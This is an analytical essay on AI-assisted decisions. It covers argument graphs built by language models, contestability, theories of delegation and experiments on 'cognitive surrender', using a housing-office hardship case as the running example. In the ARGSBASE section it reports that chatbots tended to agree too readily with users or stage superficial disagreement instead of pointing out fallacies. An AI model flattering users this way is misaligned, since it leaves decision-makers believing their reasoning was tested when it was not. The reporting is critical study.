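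1. The language model reads the 41 pages and produces candidate arguments, together with the links between them, in a structured format.
2. Each argument carries a pointer to the passage it came from. If the official doubts that the tenant has savings, she can open the March bank statement from that node.
3. The solver calculates which arguments hold up. It always returns the same result for the same graph, and the language model plays no part in this step.
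4. The official edits the graph by changing a weight, adding an attack or introducing a premise. The solver recalculates the whole graph, so that her edit reaches every argument that depends on it.

She could also state a requirement, such as a legal standard of proof, and have the model rebuild the graph to meet it. Vasileiou and colleagues want people to set the goals and values while the system connects claims to evidence. The official can trace how her objection changes the result, though the solver doesn't check whether the objection is true. If an ordinary chatbot changes its recommendation after she objects, she can't tell whether it did so because her objection was good.

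The effect of an edit also depends on where a person attaches it. In a medical example from Vasileiou and colleagues, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition effectively. A doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication, a reason the drug would be unsafe for this patient, as an attack on the claim that the drug is effective. The paper suggests that this could reverse the recommendation. Under DF-QuAD it could not if "prescribe" starts above the threshold, because defeating a supporter only removes support and never pushes a claim below its starting weight. The contraindication is an objection to prescribing the drug, which may still be effective against the condition, and it could reverse the recommendation if attached to "prescribe". A doctor who attached it to the wrong claim might conclude that her objection was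 too weak to change the recommendation.

The paper describes a vision and reports no experiment. It leaves open whether checking and correcting a graph takes longer than deciding without one, and whether people and systems make fewer errors together than either would alone.

A prototype with a similar design gives some early evidence on how edits spread. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents discuss a business decision and a person can intervene, for instance by cutting the budget. Software finds the conclusions that depend on the old budget, and only those are reworked. In 600 computer-generated tests, it found the same affected conclusions as an exhaustive check while inspecting about 15 per cent of the graph. In a pilot with 12 invented cases, however, the system reached a valid new decision in six and abstained in the other six. It had found what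 needed to change, but the part of the graph it passed on lacked constraints and criteria needed for a decision.

### Argumentative LLMs

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, ran a larger test of combining a language model with a solver, on the simpler task of deciding whether a claim is true. They had a language model write arguments for and against a claim and give each argument a starting weight. DF-QuAD then calculated the claim's strength, and the system answered "true" if the strength was above 0.5. They chose this threshold because it suited the task and did not tune it.

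The smaller graphs had one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The larger ones added one argument supporting and one attacking each of those two, which made seven arguments including the claim. The claim's starting score was either a neutral 0.5 or the model's estimate of how likely the claim was to be true.

Freedman and colleagues adapted three existing sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical exams, and used 500 claims from each, half of them true. They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on all three sets and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only. For comparison, they also had the models answer directly, give a confidence score, or reason step by step before answering. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the 22 combinations of model and claim set, using the smaller graphs.

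| Model and claims | Direct answer | Confidence score | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph, neutral start | Graph, model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, misconceptions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, multi-step reasoning | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

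Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning and that people can inspect and contest it. But the accuracy of the better version depends heavily on the claim's starting weight. With the smaller graphs, starting from the model's own estimate beat starting from a neutral weight in 21 of the 22 combinations. In the last three rows of the table, the graph that started from this estimate did at best barely better than asking the model how confident it was. Much of the accuracy seems to come from the estimate the model made before considering any arguments. When the answer depended on the arguments alone, GPT-3.5-turbo got 56 per cent right on the reasoning claims, where guessing would get about 50.

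Freedman and colleagues also define two properties that make a graph contestable. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The official's point that the tenant already owed the £900 is pro, because it attacks an argument that attacks the waiver. The properties are:

- Raising the starting weight of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
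- Adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

They prove that DF-QuAD has both. In one example, the system wrongly called a claim false because of an attacking argument with a weight of 0.9. A user noticed that the argument relied on a fallacy and reduced its weight to 0.5, which changed the answer to "true".

Both properties allow an edit to have no effect, although Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that an intervention will have a measurable effect. For example, if one argument against a waiver has a strength of 1, A is 1 regardless of the other objections' strengths, so refuting one of those changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues note that another rule satisfies stricter versions of the properties, but even then the number may change without crossing the threshold. The properties also don't distinguish good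 challenges from bad ones, so a user who wrongly lowered the weight of a sound argument could just as easily turn a correct answer into a false one.

In the housing office, a decision is contestable if a person can challenge its grounds and the challenge can change the outcome. Whoever can edit a contestable graph has this power. The tenant receives only a letter, so he can't attack the savings argument unless the city shows it to him and accepts his reply.

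### Two tools for arguing with language models

Freedman and colleagues have not yet tested their method with users. Two recent projects built interfaces and collected people's reactions to them, though neither uses a solver.

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a tool from the University of Groningen as an example of hybrid argumentation. A user proposes a topic and discusses it with two different language models. A third model moderates by asking for clarification and helping decide whose turn it is. Fixed rules stop anyone from taking two turns in a row and give the user at least one turn in three. A fourth model stays out of the discussion and keeps a running list of agreements, open questions, and claims with their supporting premises. The list helps the user follow the discussion but isn't used to calculate an outcome.

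The team recruited twelve people online, who used the tool on topics of their choice and filled in a questionnaire. All agreed that it helped them consider several perspectives, and eleven said they would like to use such a system again. The study had no comparison group and did not test the participants' reasoning, so it shows only that they liked the tool. One participant found that the models sometimes agreed too readily with the user. Turkstra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may produce answers that please the user, or superficial disagreement that makes them seem like opponents. The models were instructed to point out fallacies, but they tended to change the subject instead. An official might therefore think her draft had survived criticism from two opponents when neither had really tested it.

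*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the user more control over the argument itself. It uses Toulmin's division of an argument into claim, data and warrant. The software extracts these parts from a collection of documents, along with any qualifications, rebuttals and backing for the warrant, and keeps the resulting graph fixed as a record. The user builds her own argument in a separate workspace, where a language model can propose additions but only she can accept them. She can also set a piece of evidence aside to see whether her conclusion still holds without it. A language model then makes a new judgment from the changed graph, so the same graph may not always lead to the same result.

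Vink and colleagues show why the warrants matter with a scenario in which a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and four against it, but 12 of the 16 come from four studies in mice. A clinical trial had found no benefit from adding the drug to existing therapy. Tumours responded in 27.7 per cent of patients who received both and in 36.0 per cent of those who received only the existing therapy. The favourable evidence depends on results in mice carrying over to people, an assumption that none of the papers states. GroundWork displays this assumption as an inferred warrant, so the researcher can question it and narrow her claim to mice.

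Vink and colleagues then showed GroundWork to a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist in guided sessions of about an hour. All four recognised the parts of an argument from their own work. The study did not compare GroundWork with other tools or measure whether the participants reasoned better with it. The analyst worried about losing control, because sorting documents was also a way of coming to understand them. Likewise, an official who receives a finished graph of the tenant's file might know the file less well than one who drew the graph herself.

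### Errors on the way into the graph

A solver can't correct a graph that misrepresents the file. Vasileiou and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on separate argumentation tasks but worse when performing them in sequence, because errors carried over between steps. In *Towards Neurosymbolic Argumentative Agents*, Panisson and Trajano report that models translate simple arguments into formal ones efficiently but need more examples in the instructions for complex arguments.

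Small mistakes in the graph can reverse the outcome. Suppose the model records the official's point that the tenant already owed the £900 as support for the savings argument instead of an attack on it. The savings argument then rises to 0.80, and in the final graph the waiver drops from 0.55 to 0.30. Or suppose the model lists the savings twice, once from the bank statement and once from a caseworker's summary of it. In the first graph, the two attackers, each scored 0.6, combine to 0.84, and the waiver falls from 0.60 to 0.48. DF-QuAD counts them as separate reasons because nothing in the graph shows that both refer to the same £900.

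Pointers to the source help an official catch some of these errors. If she opens both passages, she will probably notice the duplicate. But a pointer only shows where a claim came from, and the March statement does show £900. She also has to read the April statement to learn that the money is gone.

People also leave out premises they take for granted, and Panisson and Trajano use language models to supply them. When the tenant writes that he is behind with the rent, the model might add the premise that his landlord will evict him. He may believe this, or he may only have meant that he cannot pay any more. If the official reads the addition as part of his statement, she may later accuse him of exaggerating.

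### Where the weights come from

Freedman and colleagues accept that rating an argument's strength is subjective and that people would probably disagree about it. They therefore judge the model's ratings by whether those ratings lead to correct answers about the claims. The city can't do this for hardship cases because there is no list of correct waivers. An official who sees 0.6 next to the savings argument may take it for a measurement, but she can't tell whether 0.5 would have been more accurate.

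If the official provided the weights, the graph would reflect her own judgment. Battaglia, Baroni and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating User Preferences into Gradual Bipolar Argumentation for Personalised Decision Support*, argue that weighted graphs should take individual preferences into account and need a suitable method for handling them. But if every official used her own weights, similar tenants could get different decisions, which is one reason a city might prefer to set them centrally. Whoever provides the weights, the official could vary them to see whether the recommendation changes. In the tenant's case it changes between 0.5 and 0.4, so the arguments in the graph don't settle the matter without a view on where the burden of proof lies.

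Some judgments don't fit a single number. The lawyer in Vink and colleagues' study explained that a Supreme Court ruling takes precedence over lower-court rulings, and the immunologist gave little weight to papers that had not been peer reviewed. DF-QuAD combines weak arguments regardless of such ranks. Seven lower-court rulings with a strength of 0.3 each combine to 0.92 and outweigh one Supreme Court ruling at 0.9, which is not how a lawyer would count precedents. Vink and colleagues recommend that systems record an argument's role, its source and the standing of its evidence separately, and let experts judge how much the evidence matters.

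### What the graph explains

Freedman and colleagues call their graphs faithful explanations because the arguments and weights fully determine the answer. They contrast the graphs with step-by-step reasoning, which comes with no such guarantee. The claim holds for the calculation from the graph to the answer but doesn't cover how the model chose the arguments and weights.

Suppose the model has learned to associate a certain postcode with repayment. It might then rate the savings argument at 0.6 instead of 0.4, without the postcode appearing in the graph. The official would see a plausible argument about savings and a correct calculation. She or an auditor could look for such influences by changing the postcode in the file, generating the graph several times for each version, and comparing the weights.

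For some purposes the origin of an argument doesn't matter. If the tenant has savings, this counts against a waiver whatever led the model to mention it, and the official can check the claim herself. She can't check an argument the model left out in the same way, because the graph has no node for it and no pointer to the evidence. If the graph omits the daughter's asthma, the official will find the doctor's letter only if she reads the file.

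## What it means to delegate a cognitive task

An official who works from the argument graph without opening the 41 pages has let software read the file for her. She might describe this as using a tool, taking advice or handing over part of her job. If she handed over the reading, we can ask whether she meant to, what she still does herself, and whether she could take the task back.

### Relying on another agent for a result

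Computer scientists needed a theory of delegation because they think of a software agent as a program that acts on someone's behalf. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone proposed one in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). A year later, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, put the basic idea informally: one agent needs or likes an action of another and includes it in its own plan. Suppose the official wants to know the tenant's average income and leaves the calculation to a colleague. The simplest kind of delegation has six conditions:

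- She wants the figure.
- She believes that her colleague is able to work it out.
- She believes that he will do so in time.
- She prefers to get it through him.
- She makes it her goal to get it through him.
- She aims not to work it out herself.

The first four conditions describe her trust in the colleague, and the other two describe her decision to rely on him. She could trust him completely and still add up the payslips herself. If she then compares the totals, she is using his as a second opinion and has not delegated the task.

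A person delegates a cognitive task when she wants a result that takes thinking, relies on another agent to produce it, and doesn't plan to do that thinking herself. The other agent can be a machine, since Falcone and Castelfranchi allow this basic form of delegation to something that doesn't think. The definition doesn't require the delegate to do the task well or the person to have had the right to hand it over.

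Checking the result is a separate action. The official can do it herself, leave it to the delegate, give it to a third party or skip it. How much checking she can realistically do depends on the task. She can check a page reference in a minute, but she would have to do the reading she wanted to avoid to check a summary for omissions.

### Weak, mild and strong delegation

Weak delegation involves no request, agreement or influence. The official may know that the arrears team examines every bank statement for its own purposes, and skip the statements because she expects the team to have noticed anything odd. The team does not know that she is relying on it.

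Strong delegation, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call "strict" in the 1999 paper, requires an agreement. The official asks her colleague for the figure, he accepts, and both know he has made a commitment to her. If he forgets, she can complain to him, whereas the arrears team never promised her anything. Elsewhere they describe mild delegation, in which one agent provokes the behaviour it wants without asking for it. The official might copy a pedantic colleague into an email containing her sums, expecting him to correct them.

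If Piwek is right that language models take on no commitments, prompting one is closer to mild delegation than to strong delegation. The official makes a request, as in strong delegation, and the model may even reply that it will check carefully, but nobody has promised her anything. She has induced the output she wanted. The vendor may have made promises to the city, but they concern the software in general and not this tenant's file.

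Longin and Nguyen (2009), in *Delegation as a communicative act*, think that delegation takes more than reliance. On their account, someone who delegates must also tell the delegate that she is relying on it and give it a new permission or duty, which she must have the authority to do. In their example, a car owner asks a mechanic for a repair and thereby gives him permission to work on the car. This account seems too narrow for thinking tasks, since the colleague needed no new permission to add up payslips he could already see. But it draws attention to authority, which the reliance account leaves aside. An official can rely on software to decide about hardship even if she has no authority to pass that decision on. It is clearer to call this delegation and ask separately whether she was entitled to do it.

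### Open and closed delegation

"Add the net pay on these three payslips and divide by three" is closed delegation, because it prescribes the steps. "Find out whether the tenant can afford £15 a week" is open, because it sets a goal and leaves the system to decide which documents to use, whether the month of the funeral counts as ordinary, and how to treat the £900. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that anyone who delegates an action in this open way also delegates some of the thinking about it, at least working out how to do it.

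An instruction can also leave open whether to act at all. If the official tells the system to flag the file "if anything looks unusual", the system has to apply some standard of what is unusual. If it doesn't flag the file, she can't tell whether the file was ordinary or the standard was too narrow.

People delegate openly partly because they don't know enough to prescribe the steps. The official can't list the pages that matter before someone has read them. The price is that a capable delegate is more likely to return something she did not expect, which may or may not be welcome. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several levels of help, which we can apply to a request for a draft refusal based on the tenant's savings in March:

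- **Literal help:** the system produces the draft.
- **Overhelp:** it adds a repayment schedule.
- **Critical help:** it drafts a refusal based on the promised extra hours, because the savings have gone.
- **Hyper-critical help:** it produces no refusal and warns her that she would struggle to defend one.

The last two may be the most valuable to her, but she has to notice that the system has departed from her request. If it replaced a weak reason with a stronger one without telling her, she could sign a refusal whose grounds she had never considered.

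### Offloading, extension, advice and deference

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce mental work. An official who writes "£12 left" on a sticky note offloads a memory, but nobody else does the thinking for her. Delegation usually reduces mental work too, but the simplest appeals in Nevada suggest that it doesn't always.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a more radical idea, the extended mind. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, summarise their best-known example. Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as cognitive when a brain performed it, it still counts when part of it happens outside the brain, provided that part is trustworthy, reliable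 and accessible.

If they are right, Otto has not delegated anything, because delegation needs two parties and the notebook is part of him. The claim that a tool is part of its user is weaker for an AI system, even one that an official has used every day for years. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that theories of the extended mind were developed around passive objects whose owner was the only source of new content. A language model, unlike Otto's notebook, produces new content, including arguments that the official has never seen.

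A person who receives advice still reaches the conclusion herself. The recommendation "recover at £15 a week" is advice to an official who weighs it against her own view of the file and could say what would make her reject it. An official who has no view of her own has delegated the conclusion. Someone who sees only the signed letters can't tell which of the two happened.

Deference means accepting a judgment because of who made it. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning. Deference often accompanies delegation, but either can occur alone. If the official overhears a payroll specialist say that the payslips are wrong and believes him, she defers to him without having given him a task. If she leaves the adding-up to a trainee who is no better at it than she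 is, only to save time, she delegates without deferring.

### From a calculator to a hidden selection of facts

Dividing £1,170 by £15 on a calculator is closed delegation of a very small task. The official chooses the figures and the operation, the device returns 78, and she decides what 78 weeks of deductions would mean for the tenant. It is also offloading, and the choice of term matters little here.

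Route navigation is a more open task. If she drives to the tenant's flat, she enters the address and the software chooses the roads. Unless she changes the settings, it also applies its default standard of a good route, such as the shortest time. She can tell whether she has arrived but not whether another route would have been better. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues observe that people who regularly use such software come to treat its route as the way to go rather than as a recommendation.

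Once the official or the city's IT department has switched on a spam filter, it sorts every message before she sees it, without a new request. If the tenant emails a new bank statement and the filter sends it to junk, she will decide on an incomplete file. On Longin and Nguyen's account, she may not have delegated anything, because she never told the filter that she was relying on it. On the reliance account, she has delegated the sorting if she knows about the filter and therefore doesn't check the junk herself.

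When a model drafts the official's reasons, how much she delegates depends on what she gives it. If she types "£900 went on arrears, £12 a week left, waive", she delegates only the wording, but if she types "refuse" and asks for reasons, she delegates the justification too, and the tenant will receive reasons that played no part in the decision. She may sign the letter without feeling that it is hers. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite research on an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people felt no ownership of AI-written text but still declared themselves its authors.

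The hardest case is a model that chooses which facts an official sees. Suppose the screen shows a new official a two-page summary that omits the doctor's letter, and she takes it for the whole file. Her decision depends on the model's selection, but she doesn't know that anything has been selected, so she can't prefer to have the model do it or decide not to do it herself. Only the first of the six conditions holds, because she wants the relevant facts.

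It is therefore more accurate to say that the city delegated the selection and that the official depends on it. If we said she had delegated it, we would blame her for a choice she never made. But if a colleague tells her that the summary leaves documents out and she keeps using it, she delegates too. Many officials will be somewhere in between. They know something is missing, because the file has 41 pages and the summary two, but they don't know what standard the software used to leave it out.

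### Dividing the official's task

Deciding on the waiver involves finding facts, generating options, weighing reasons, reaching a conclusion and justifying it. The official can delegate any of these steps and keep the rest.

| Part she delegates | What the system might return | What this leaves her |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | £12 a week left after rent and food; £900 in the bank in March | She decides what follows from these facts but cannot consider any that are missing. |
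| Generating options | Waive, or recover £15 a week | She chooses between the two, and may never think of £5 a week or a postponement. |
| Weighing | The risk to the rent counts for more than the savings | She draws the conclusion, but to judge the weighing she would have to do it again. |
| Concluding | Recover the full sum at £15 a week | She can accept or reject an outcome that she did not reach herself. |
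| Justifying | A letter with reasons | She has made the decision and needs to check that the letter gives her actual reasons. |

Weighing reasons and reaching a conclusion usually go together, but an official who finds the reasons evenly balanced might let the system decide, as she might toss a coin. She would then have done all the weighing herself and delegated only the conclusion.

Delegating even a small early part of a task can affect everything that follows. An official who delegates only the fact-finding keeps four of the five parts, but if the doctor's letter is missing from the facts she receives, she will weigh, conclude and justify without it. Delegating a single estimate can also decide the outcome. An official who counts serious arrears as twice as bad as the lost money will waive if the system puts the probability of serious arrears at 0.6 and collect if the estimate is 0.4,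 even though the values are entirely her own.

Delegating the justification for a decision comes too late to change the outcome, but it removes a check on that decision. People sometimes discover they have no good reason for what they decided only when they try to write one down.

### Where the machine fits into thinking

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave (2026) add a System 3, an AI system that a person can consult and that reasons outside their head. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues criticise this theory and defend System 0, which some of them proposed earlier with other colleagues.

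System 0 comes before the other two. It is AI that filters and ranks information before a person starts to think, adapts to her behaviour, and becomes part of her mind through habitual use. For example, the AI overview in Google's search results does the searching for her and shapes what she knows when she begins. Not all AI qualifies, and systems can meet the conditions to different degrees. In the housing office, typing "can he afford £15 a week?" fits System 3. The screen is closer to System 0 when it has sorted the file into four arguments on one side and three on the other before the official arrives.

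Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues make three objections to System 3. First, AI increasingly works in the background, without anyone consulting it. Second, cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, is ordinary deference and can be explained without a new system. Third, people don't surrender to themselves, so whatever they surrender to can't be part of their minds.

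The first objection shows that System 3 is incomplete, but people still consult chatbots all the time. In the second, the critics predict that a confident human adviser would have produced the same results as the AI in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but they did not test this. They also cite an experiment in which AI systems amplified people's biases more than other people did, which suggests that AI and human influence may differ. The third objection also applies to System 0. Its proponents write that we delegate tasks to it, but if it is part of the mind, there is no second party to delegate to.

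Their own worry is about whose aims System 0 serves. They use "cognitive colonization" to describe a system that becomes part of how a person thinks while its output serves objectives that others chose, that she can't see, and that she would reject on reflection. After years with the software, an official might start to treat arrears as exactly one and a half times as bad as lost money, without knowing that the finance department chose that figure. She might keep doing so even when the software is off. A calculator wouldn't have this effect, because its user directs the work.

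Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that System 0 can colonise a person even though it is part of her mind, because it joined her mind later. System 1 also produces biases that people would disown, but the paper considers it native to the person because it belongs to her brain. This argument is awkward for supporters of the extended mind, since Clark and Chalmers argued that it shouldn't matter whether a process takes place in the brain. The paper presents colonisation as a theoretical construct, not a phenomenon that researchers have already isolated.

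Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo consider AI that contributes to a sentence while someone is writing it. They imagine a speaker who is trying to say what is wrong with a philosopher's writing and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it as what he meant. They call the equivalent with AI "midtended cognition" and place it between intention, which comes from within, and extension into the world. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person intentionally makes something, and she keeps some sense of being the author of the result.

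They describe midtended cognition along two dimensions, width and depth. Width is how much context the system uses, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. Depth is how finely the person's and the machine's contributions are mixed. At the shallow end, the two exchange whole texts or paragraphs, which is conversation. Midtended cognition begins at the level of words and extends to single letters and movements. At the deepest level, a device would connect directly to the brain.

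Suppose the official types "The tenant's remaining income is" and the software suggests "sufficient". She accepts it and keeps writing. This is hard to call delegation, because she never handed over a task or left part of it out of her plan. Yet if she would otherwise have written "tight", the suggestion may have settled the case. Requiring a sense of authorship doesn't help to distinguish these situations, because Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that people make suggested words their own for many reasons: they were about to write them, they trust the system, they are lazy, or they fear that their own words would be worse. Only the first reason would make us fairly confident that the official had judged the tenant's income to be sufficient.

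### Why the definition leaves out the loss of skill

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, use "delegation" for something harmful. They introduce it as the progressive outsourcing of reasoning, in contrast to amplification, in which person and machine perform better together and the person's own ability stays intact. To tell the two apart, they propose testing people from time to time without the AI. If Q(t) is a person's unaided score at time *t*, her drift rate is

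(Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁).

A negative drift rate indicates delegation. Suppose the official reviews 100 old files and judges whether the overpayment in each is recoverable, a question that usually has a correct answer. She gets 80 right in January and 74 in July, so her drift rate is minus one file a month.

The test is useful, but it is a poor definition of delegation. An official who signed every recommendation unread and still scored 80 in July would not be in the delegation regime, although she had handed over the whole task. An official whose score fell because she spent six months on other work would count as delegating. The definition also makes delegation weaken people's skills by definition, when whether it does is one of the main things researchers want to find out. With a neutral definition, we can first establish what the official handed over and then measure whether her skills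 changed.

Di Santi and Florida also calculate a dependency ratio by dividing the AI's score alone by the score the person and AI achieve together. If both scores are 80, the ratio is 1, which they interpret as dominance by the AI. But the ratio would also be 1 if the person had ignored the AI and scored 80 on her own.

Di Santi and Florida tested their measures in a computer simulation without human participants. No arrangement of person and AI did better than the stronger of the two alone, even when the person's skill did not decline. That changed only when they added a term that let human ability contribute to the joint result. These findings follow from the simulation's assumptions and can't establish how much skill real officials lose.

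### What people say they would delegate

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked Americans about 100 tasks, including everyday chores and work that requires expertise. They kept 992 of 1,000 responses, each about one task. Half the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else to do it. Respondents could choose no AI, a person leading with AI assistance, an AI leading with human assistance, or full automation.

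In both groups, the most popular choice was for a person to lead with AI assistance. None of the 100 tasks had an average response in favour of full automation. Trust in the AI was most strongly correlated with willingness to delegate, and people were more reluctant to delegate tasks that required social skills or creativity. Each task received only about five responses, and respondents often disagreed, so the results are more reliable for the overall pattern than for any particular task. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most disputed tasks. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so few respondents can have used an AI system that could do much of what they were asked to imagine.

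Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Between April and July 2026, each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. They said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Average ratings included 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.96 for work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. In 15.0 per cent of the answers people wanted to delegate the entire task, and in 16.0 per cent none of it. The questions differ too much from those of 2019 for the answers to show a trend.

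Trust was again the strongest predictor. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, after adjustment for other factors. People wanted to delegate slightly less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference after adjustment.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep oversight or the final say. One participant wanted a system to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Of the 2,156 written answers they could classify, 66.2 per cent included a request for help or collaboration and 48.0 per cent included a request for the AI to carry out the task, but only 8.8 per cent explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision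 for the person. Some people may not have mentioned their own control because they took it for granted. The researchers also put the question only to people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task.

Wheeler and colleagues recommend considering separately how much work an AI does, how involved the person is, how much the AI leads and who has authority over important decisions. This fits the housing office, where the official could delegate all five parts of the thinking and still keep full authority to approve or reject the outcome.

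The answers concern imagined situations, and people may behave differently when a deadline is near and a finished draft is on the screen. *The social consequences of AI delegation*, a proposal for research on people who use language models in place of their own deliberation, describes the evidence of actual delegation as uneven. The surveys also mostly asked people about delegating their own tasks. In half of Lubars and Tan's survey, respondents imagined asking someone else to do a task, which is the closest the surveys come to the tenant's position. Unlike those respondents, who could say how much AI they wanted, the tenant has no say in how much of his case the official delegates.

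## What delegation does to the person who delegates

An official who lets software recommend an outcome wants to save time and decide at least as well as before. Whether she succeeds depends partly on how delegating changes her behaviour. She may stop checking the software's recommendations, misjudge which cases she should decide herself, ask it to do things she wouldn't do herself, or become less able to work without it. Researchers have studied each of these effects, mostly in tasks with a known right answer.

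### Checking an answer that may be wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured cognitive surrender, which is the adoption of AI answers with little scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant answered seven questions that each suggest a quick, wrong answer. Suppose, for example, that a flat and a parking space together cost £1,100 a month, and the flat costs £1,000 more than the space. Many people would say the space costs £100, but it costs £50 and the flat costs £1,050.

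Participants with access to the chatbot could consult it on every question or ignore it. It ran on GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first experiment, held in a laboratory with 359 people, and in the third, held online with 450.

| Experiment | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
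|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The last two columns include questions on which people had access to the chatbot but didn't open it. In the first experiment, they opened it on just over half the questions. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

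The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how much judgment people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without it got more than half the questions wrong. Some of those counted as following the chatbot would therefore have given the same answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

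Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the answers people gave, without observing how they thought. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer in 73.2 per cent of cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7 per cent they rejected it and answered correctly, and in the rest they rejected it but still got the question wrong. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered.

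Access to the chatbot made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. In the third, where people reported their confidence after every question, they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

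The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. The time limit reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Hurried people with a correct chatbot still did much better than unhurried people without one. However, these frequent users had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may also have differed from the others in other ways.

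In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they were more selective and not just more suspicious. But rewards and feedback improved unaided answers even more. When the chatbot was wrong, the rewarded group scored 19 points below its unaided score, and the other group scored 12 points below. The unaided scores come from only one question per person, so the difference between 12 and 19 is weak evidence.

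Shaw and Nave changed the reward and the feedback together, so they can't tell which one helped. This matters in the housing office, where feedback is scarce. The city could pay officials for accuracy, but nobody tells them the next day whether a refusal pushed the tenant into arrears. The city could give officials feedback on simpler questions, such as whether an overpayment is recoverable, by adding old files whose answers are known to their work.

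### What a half-wrong assistant shows about a better one

Few offices would keep an assistant that was wrong half the time. If *r* is the share of questions the chatbot gets right, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, their expected percentage of correct answers is

71.0 × r + 31.5 × (1 − r).

If the chatbot were right half the time (*r* = 0.5), people would score about 51, compared with the 45.8 they achieved alone. They would break even with a chatbot that was right 36 per cent of the time and score 69 with one that was right 95 per cent of the time. On average, then, even a very poor assistant would have helped people with these questions, though it hurt them whenever it was wrong.

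This supports Shaw and Nave's view that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave sets a stricter standard, that the system should help people when it is right and not harm them when it is wrong.

Participants in the first two experiments also had little reason to be suspicious. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so they had to rely on their previous experience of chatbots, and the model made these mistakes only because Shaw and Nave instructed it to. The experiments show that people miss errors they don't expect, but not how closely people would check an assistant they knew to be unreliable, or one that was wrong one time in a hundred.

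A better assistant would make fewer errors, but the official might also check for them less. Suppose the software is wrong on 50 of 100 files and she catches a fifth of the mistakes, so 40 get through. If it is wrong on only five and she has stopped checking, all five get through, and the city still makes far fewer mistakes than before. But those five might all concern tenants whose employers use an unusual payslip, and these tenants would need the check she no longer does.

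The formula also requires correct answers to check against. Hardship decisions have none, so the formula applies only to the facts behind them, such as whether the tenant still has the £900.

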